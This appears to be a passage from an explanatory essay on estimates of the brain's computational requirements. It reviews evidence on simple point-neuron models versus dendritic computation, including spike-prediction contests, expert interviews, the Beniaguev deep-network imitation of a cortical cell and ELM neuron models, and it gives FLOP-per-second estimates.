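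The competition is weak evidence that biological detail is unnecessary, because few detailed models took part. None entered by the deadline, and one that arrived late would have come third. In *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Eliasmith, who builds large brain models, suggests that simple models may do better in such contests because they have fewer parameters and so avoid overfitting (fitting the quirks of the training data). If so, the result partly reflects how hard detailed models are to tune.

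Jolivet and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by testing simple models against a detailed model instead of a living cell. With random input current, generalised integrate-and-fire models reproduced 70 to 80 per cent of the detailed model's spikes to within 2 ms. But the detailed model was itself a point neuron, with several ion currents and no dendrites, and they chose a type of cell that adapts very little.

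### What injection into the cell body leaves out

A neuron in a living brain receives input at thousands of synapses spread over its dendrites, which combine those inputs before current reaches the cell body. Injecting current directly into the cell body bypasses this step, so the model only has to convert the current into spikes. A high score on such a test is therefore good evidence that the model reproduces spike generation, but not that it reproduces the processing in the dendrites.

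Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, makes this objection in *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter* (Open Philanthropy, 2019). He accepts that integrate-and-fire models fit this kind of experiment very accurately, better than biophysical models could at the time. But he says nobody could yet measure how a neuron responds to a realistic pattern of synaptic input. Researchers couldn't image all the inputs to one cell. They could activate chosen synapses with a laser, but only one after another, and they didn't know which patterns occur naturally.

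One task in the 2009 competition partly addressed this problem. Experimenters injected current into both the cell body of a pyramidal cell and its main dendrite, 600 to 700 micrometres away. Naud and Gerstner give a score of 83.8 per cent for this task. A threshold model won, which surprised Gerstner and Naud, but it had two extra equations for the dendrite, so it was no longer a point neuron. These would add little computation. However, injecting current at two sites only crudely imitates input from thousands of synapses, and Gerstner and Naud regarded several local effects in dendrites as beyond the scope of threshold models.

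In experiments on the retina, the input is light, so the ganglion cell's dendrites do their normal work. If a simple model predicts the cell's output, it has captured whatever those dendrites contributed. Carlsmith makes this point but notes that some prominent forms of dendritic computation don't occur in the retina.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone knows how accurate a model's predictions have to be. Neuroscientists still disagree about when the exact timing of spikes matters and when the average rate is enough. In one large simulation, adding a single spike reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Real brains tolerate a lot of noise, so they probably don't depend on every spike, and a model that misses a quarter of them might be good enough. But the missed spikes might be the ones that matter. Carlsmith compares such a model to someone who can predict the sounds,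 volume and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

### Circuits built from point neurons

A circuit with a known function is a better test, since the model either performs that function or fails. Carlsmith describes a group of about 30 neurons that produces the rhythms of a crab's stomach. Single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley models, which are point neurons but far more detailed than LIF, reproduce these rhythms well. Very different settings of the cells and synapses produce much the same rhythm. But Eve Marder, who has studied the circuit for decades, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

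In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) tested the LIF neuron itself in a much larger circuit, the brain of the adult fruit fly. They started from a wiring map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. They modeled every neuron with the LIF equation and used each neuron's neurotransmitter to determine its effect on other cells. They then switched on chosen sensory neurons in the simulation and observed which other neurons became active.

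When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons that detect sugar or water in the model, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the brain's feeding region would make motor neurons fire. The researchers checked those predictions in live flies by activating the neurons with light and watching the flies' behaviour. The model further predicted how different tastes interact, and it identified a small circuit that makes the fly groom its antennae.

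These results are impressive for such simple neurons, but they mostly concern which cells become active, not when each one spikes. They also come from fairly direct routes between sensing and movement, where the outcome may depend mostly on the wiring and little on the neuron's equation. The model's neurons stay silent until something excites them, so it can't simulate what happens when inhibition quiets a cell that normally fires by itself. It also leaves out direct electrical contacts between neurons and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond.

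In a more direct comparison, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle built two versions of a model of mouse visual cortex in 2020, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same wiring. The core of the network used compartmental neurons in one version and generalised integrate-and-fire neurons in the other. For the questions the team studied, the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates.

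That agreement is encouraging for point neurons, but it arose partly because Billeh and colleagues tuned both versions to match recordings from mice. The compartmental neurons also had passive dendrites, with spike-producing channels only at the cell body. The comparison therefore shows that a cell's shape made little difference to average activity in this network, but it couldn't show the effect of dendrites that generate their own spikes.

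### Where the experts disagreed

Because the experiments were incomplete, Carlsmith relied partly on the judgement of neuroscientists. Anthony Zador was the clearest supporter of simple models. In *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), he says that integrate-and-fire neurons, "or something like them", capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. He thinks it matters that neurons send discrete spikes at particular moments, but that how they generate those spikes matters little. He compares the problem to building a car modelled on an existing one, where you need to copy the engine and the wheels but not the thread count on the bolts.

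Zador's view is somewhat more credible because he started from the opposite one. Much of his doctoral work explored the idea that dendritic computation is the key difference between brains and artificial networks. He concluded that dendritic computation makes a neuron somewhat more powerful, but no more powerful than a handful of artificial neurons. He also admits that gut feeling and scientific taste shape his views here.

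Stephen Larson co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), he said that no model had yet captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. A very simple network can make a simulated worm crawl forwards, but it needs retraining to crawl backwards. Larson thinks integrate-and-fire neurons are unlikely to be enough even for this animal.

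The worm is a poor test of the LIF neuron because almost none of its neurons spike, as Larson points out. The failure to simulate it also doesn't show that its neurons are computationally powerful. In *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, attributes the failure to the difficulty of finding the right parameters. He doubts that an animal that mainly swims around and follows food needs much computation.

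De Schutter thinks neuroscience can't yet put any limit on the detail that might matter, though unlike Larson, he doesn't predict that simple models will fail. He also thinks many common simplifications survive because they are "the way we do things". He expects evolution to have made brains complicated, because overlapping mechanisms protect an animal when a mutation disables one of them. This is a good reason to expect a lot of machinery inside a neuron, but much of it could be backup that a simulation wouldn't need to copy.

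Much of the dispute is over the burden of proof. Larson would assume the worst case until somebody shows that a simplification works. That is sensible for a project to copy a worm faithfully, but Carlsmith wanted a best guess, and assuming the worst case is a bad way to make one. He reports that several of the experts he consulted expected models simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley to be adequate, and he expects that many computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree. He warns that his sample was unrepresentative and probably leaned towards low figures.

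### Artificial networks and the choice of success stories

Carlsmith finds some support for simple neuron models in artificial neural networks. The units in these networks only add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, yet the networks perform very complex tasks, and they can do far more now than when he wrote in 2020. No network built from biologically detailed neurons has had comparable practical success. The exact function an artificial unit applies also matters little. The ReLU, which has a sharp corner, works well, although early researchers thought they needed a smooth S-shaped curve. By analogy, the details of how a biological neuron produces a spike may not matter much.

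This is strong evidence that intelligent behaviour doesn't require complicated units, but much weaker evidence about how much computation the brain's neurons perform, because it doesn't show how many artificial units it takes to match one neuron. The low estimates need only a small correction if the answer is a handful, as Zador thinks, but a large one if it is hundreds or thousands, as some attempts to imitate single neurons with deep networks suggest. Swapping one function for another doesn't help to settle this, because both act on a single sum of all the inputs, and the disagreement is about whether a neuron forms such a sum at all.

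Larson objects to the evidence from successful simple models because researchers may have explained the easy cases first. If the remaining cases are unexplained because simple models can't explain them, the successes are a poor guide to the rest of the brain. Carlsmith accepts that his own list of results has this weakness, since it would have left out models that did badly.

Marblestone replies that researchers have mostly succeeded where they had good experimental access. They understand the retina and the spinal cord fairly well because they can identify and measure the inputs and outputs, which is much harder deep in the cortex. This convincingly explains why the cortex still lacks a good simple model, so that lack isn't evidence of hidden complexity. But it doesn't make the retina representative of the cortex. Information flows almost entirely one way through the retina, whereas the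 cortex has extensive feedback and different types of cell.

The spike-prediction competitions are less open to Larson's objection, because the organisers chose the cells in advance and scored every entry on data the modellers hadn't seen. The plain LIF neuron predicted spikes badly, while adaptive versions did well. But the organisers could only set tasks that were possible with an electrode, so the best-controlled evidence for point neurons comes mostly from experiments that bypass the dendrites.

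## How dendritic computation could raise the estimate

A point neuron model leaves out where on the cell an input arrives, which can matter in a real neuron because the dendrites process inputs before passing them on. Carlsmith thinks this processing is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions need. Dendrites certainly do things that a point neuron can't, but it is much less clear how much arithmetic a simulation needs to reproduce those things.

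### What happens in the branches

Inputs interact even in a dendrite that can't produce spikes. The current through an open synapse depends on the membrane voltage at that point. If one excitatory synapse has just raised that voltage, a neighbouring synapse passes less current, so two inputs on the same branch can have less effect than two inputs on separate branches.

NMDA receptors, which are channels at excitatory synapses, can reverse this. Magnesium ions block them at the resting voltage, but the block weakens as the local voltage rises, so a synapse passes more current when its neighbours are active too. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which gives later inputs time to add to it. If enough nearby synapses are active together, they can set off a local surge of voltage called an NMDA spike. The same inputs may therefore have a much larger effect when clustered on one stretch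 of branch than when scattered across the tree.

Dendrites also contain voltage-dependent channels that can produce spikes within the branches. A spike from the cell body can travel back into the dendrites, and if it coincides with the right kind of input there, the cell may fire a burst.

For *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from slices of human cortex and found unusual calcium spikes in the dendrites. The spikes were largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger them, and smaller when it was stronger. In a computer model of the cell, this let a dendrite compute exclusive or (XOR), which means responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A point neuron with a fixed threshold can't do this, because if each input alone is enough to reach the threshold, their sum is too.

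A dendrite that computes XOR differs in kind from an integrate-and-fire neuron, but XOR takes little computation. Two or three simple artificial units can compute it, and a simulation could also use a few operations to give the dendrite a response that rises and then falls.

Dendritic spikes also seem to be common. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Jason Moore and colleagues, who recorded from the cortex of freely moving rats. Dendrites produced spikes about five times as often as the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as often while the rats explored. Moore and colleagues suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that brain tissue uses. If that is right, the spikes probably do something useful, because energy is scarce. But the high rate doesn't by itself mean that simulating them takes a lot of computation, because a dendritic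 spike stays within one cell, whereas a spike in the axon reaches thousands of synapses.

### Imitating one cortical cell with a deep network

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; final version in *Neuron*, 2021). The paper measures a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it.

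They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. They then turned to a detailed compartmental model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex, with a full dendritic tree and 12 types of ion channel. They fed it random spikes at synapses across the tree and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

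Networks that had no special structure for handling time failed, however deep or wide they were. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment, succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.991. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above one without, and guessing would give 0.5.

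Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, and an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units did just as well. The cell still had its dendritic tree and its other ion channels, so most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. Some of it had other sources, because the single hidden unit that had matched the integrate-and-fire neuron still wasn't enough.

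They also simulated one branch of a different cell, with nine NMDA synapses on that branch. Four hidden units were enough to capture the branch's response, including how it differed when inputs arrived in sequence towards the cell body rather than away from it.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Jerusalem brain-research centre where the team works, puts the size of the match at 600 to 900 artificial point neurons. This makes the network sound cheaper than it is, because each unit has thousands of weighted inputs and the network recalculates everything each millisecond. Carlsmith worked out the cost from the published code:

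- The first layer takes 1,278 synaptic inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels, or 5.7 million multiply-adds per millisecond.
- The other six layers take 6 × 128 × 35 × 128, or 3.4 million.

The total is roughly 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond. Each counts as two FLOPs, so one cell takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 cells take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is about four million times the figure for updating LIF neurons every millisecond and twice the level that Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to require.

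Computing only when a spike arrives doesn't reduce the total much. The first layer would need very little computation, because most of its inputs are zero at any moment. But the later layers work on graded numbers that are rarely all zero, and they alone take about 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, or 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The brain's energy supply gives one reason to doubt such figures. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP a second, so 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s would require the equivalent of ten operations per molecule. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules for the equivalent of one operation, which would put the limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. His estimate is a judgement about biology, not a law of physics, but it suggests that the deep network uses more computation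 than is needed to reproduce what the cell does.

### A much smaller match

Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper bound, since there might be a smaller one that they hadn't found in training. They released their data so that others could look for one.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a much smaller model, the ELM neuron. It matched the simulated cell's spikes with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the seven-layer network. The ELM neuron resembles an LIF neuron but replaces the single leaky voltage with about 20 "memory units", each of which decays at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the synaptic input and the present state of the memory units to calculate how to change them.

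The Branch-ELM reduced the number of parameters further by using the shape of the cell. It adds up the inputs within each of 45 overlapping groups of neighbouring synapses, then passes the sums to the small network. It needed 8,104 parameters, and a version with 5,329 still scored 0.9915. Inputs on the same branch therefore seem to combine almost linearly, and most of the complexity lies in how the branches interact over time.

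At one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond, the 8,104-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^18 for the whole brain. Computing only when spikes arrive does help here, because all the synaptic currents in the model decay at the same rate, so the computer can keep one running total per branch. The remaining computation is mainly a network with 65 inputs, 40 hidden units and 20 outputs, which takes about 7,000 operations per millisecond, or 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

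Since the smaller model predicts the same cell at least as well, there is little reason left to treat 2 × 10^21 as the amount of computation needed to model dendrites. But the LIF estimate still looks too low. Even the simplest ELM neuron takes over a thousand times as much computation as an LIF neuron, and Spieler and colleagues found that accurate predictions required 10 to 20 memory units and strongly nonlinear integration.

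They also fitted an LIF neuron to the same data, and it scored only 0.912. Because spikes are rare, this score is worse than it sounds. In a cell that fires once a second, false alarms in 1 per cent of the silent milliseconds produce ten false spikes for every real one. Adding adaptation, which had helped greatly in the current-injection contests, made no difference. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the fitted models never reached their firing threshold, so some of the failure may be due to the fitting rather than the LIF neuron itself.

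Later work has put these neurons into networks. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) asked whether a fixed number of parameters is better used for more neurons or for more complex ones. They trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. At one parameter count, the best layer had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best layer had 1,024 neurons with 25 units each. They found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead. These unit counts are close to the 10 to 20 that matched the cortical cell. The similarity may be a coincidence, since predicting text is nothing like a cortical neuron's job, but the results show that moderately complex neurons can make better use of a fixed amount of computation than simpler ones.

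### Copying a cell and replacing it

All of these networks imitate a computer model of a neuron rather than a living one. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that such models are themselves simplified and may therefore not capture everything a neuron does. He also noted that many dendritic effects are stronger when inputs arrive close together in space and time. The test used random spikes spread evenly over the dendritic tree, which rarely arrive that way, so it may have understated the neuron's complexity.

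But multiplying the result by 10^11 inflates the estimate, because it treats every neuron in the brain as a large pyramidal cell. Most are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, with only a few short dendrites. Counting only the neurons of the cortex, about 16 billion by the best count (Lennie used 19 billion), lowers the seven-layer figure to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

A more basic objection is that predicting a cell exactly may take far more computation than doing its job. The networks had to reproduce the voltage at the cell body as well as each spike, although other neurons mostly receive only the spikes. Carlsmith adds that needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane doesn't mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. He also describes a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its dendrites and cell body have complicated dynamics, but researchers think these amount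 to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could calculate directly.

Better wiring may also partly replace complexity within neurons. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, trained networks of ELM neurons to recognise spoken digits and gestures. Giving each neuron related inputs, such as neighbouring sound frequencies, helped simple neurons more than complex ones. For spoken digits, it no longer helped the most complex neurons they tried. So a program that only has to do the brain's tasks might need only simpler neurons if they were connected well.

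Much simpler models also do well when the standard is less strict. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues compared a detailed model of a pyramidal cell with two small networks. A two-layer network, in which each branch applies its own nonlinearity before the cell body adds up the results, explained 94 per cent of the variance in the detailed model's response. A single-layer network, which is essentially a point neuron, explained 82 per cent. Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues found in 2018 that linear summation followed by one nonlinearity for the whole dendritic tree predicted another detailed model's voltage with over 90 per cent accuracy. Beniaguev and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind didn't combine realistic numbers of synapses, full dendritic biophysics and precise spike timing. Their objection is fair, but it matters only if the brain's tasks depend on that precision.

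### The limits of a branching tree

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general reason why dendrites shouldn't add much computation. Many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up a subset of the inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. In a branching tree, each sum passes to only one place, so there can't be more of these functions than inputs.

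Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are split among ten dendritic subunits of 100 each, the subunits take 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs and the cell body takes another 10 + 10 to combine their outputs, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can then compute more interesting functions with 11 per cent more arithmetic. At the extreme, every input has its own subunit, so the dendrites do no addition. The total is then 1,000 × 10 + 1,000 + 10 = 11,010 FLOPs, about 11 times the point neuron's.

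The seven-layer network breaks this limit because every channel receives input from all 128 channels in the layer below, which a tree doesn't allow. Much of its computation may therefore come from a structure the cell doesn't have. But real dendrites aren't perfect trees, since spikes that travel back from the cell body carry signals from one branch to others. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument plausible, but Druckmann was sceptical.

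Carlsmith himself points out a bigger weakness in the argument. It compares the subunits with a point neuron that performs one operation for every input at every time step, but his own estimate counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike a second, the neuron receives one spike per millisecond on average. Adding that spike takes one operation, not 1,000, and an LIF update takes five more, so the total is six per millisecond. Updating 100 subunits every millisecond, at 11 operations each, raises the total to 1,106, about 180 times as many.

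Using a ReLU, which takes about one operation instead of ten, would reduce the increase to about 34-fold. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled estimates that around five subunits might be enough, and with the ten-operation function, five would raise the total about tenfold. The computer could also skip subunits that have received no recent input, but NMDA currents limit how often it can do this, because in the simulated layer 5 cell they decay with a time constant of 70 ms. A subunit with ten synapses receives ten spikes a second, so if they arrive at random, it has received at least one within the past 70 ms about half the time.

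The table compares these models with 1 ms steps, assuming that all 10^11 neurons are alike.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| LIF neuron with 1,000 synapses | 6 × 10^3 | 6 × 10^14 |
| The same with 10 dendritic subunits | 1.2 × 10^5 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| The same with 100 dendritic subunits | 1.1 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM with running totals | 7 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^17 |
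| Branch-ELM, all 8,104 parameters at every step | 1.6 × 10^7 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| ELM with 53,000 parameters | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network, later layers only | 7 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Seven-layer network, all layers | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

### Teaching a single neuron to recognise digits

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's power directly. If a layer 5 cell is equivalent to a seven-layer network, researchers could use the fitted network to teach the cell a task that seven-layer networks can perform, such as classifying handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. Carlsmith thinks success at a task believed to need a very large network would be very strong evidence against simple neuron models. Christiano was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could classify handwritten digits.

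In 2021 Ilenna Jones and Konrad Kording built a model dendritic tree from simple threshold units and trained it on standard image-recognition tasks. It did well, especially when the same inputs reached several branches, though its branching structure limited its performance. A single ELM neuron has learned to add two spoken digits with about 83 per cent accuracy. But it had 100 memory units, five times as many as the standard version that matched the cortical cell. Spieler and colleagues trained it with a method that biologists don't consider plausible for a brain, and said it was unclear whether a real cortical neuron could do the task.

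A living neuron could also fail the test for reasons that have little to do with its computing power. Beniaguev and colleagues propose a scheme in which learning changes only the weights of the first layer, where the synapses are. The later layers represent the cell's fixed biophysics, so the neuron could learn only a fraction of what a freely trained seven-layer network can. The experimenters would also have to deliver precise patterns of input to a great many synapses and adjust their strengths, and the neuron might fail to learn only because they hadn't managed to do this.
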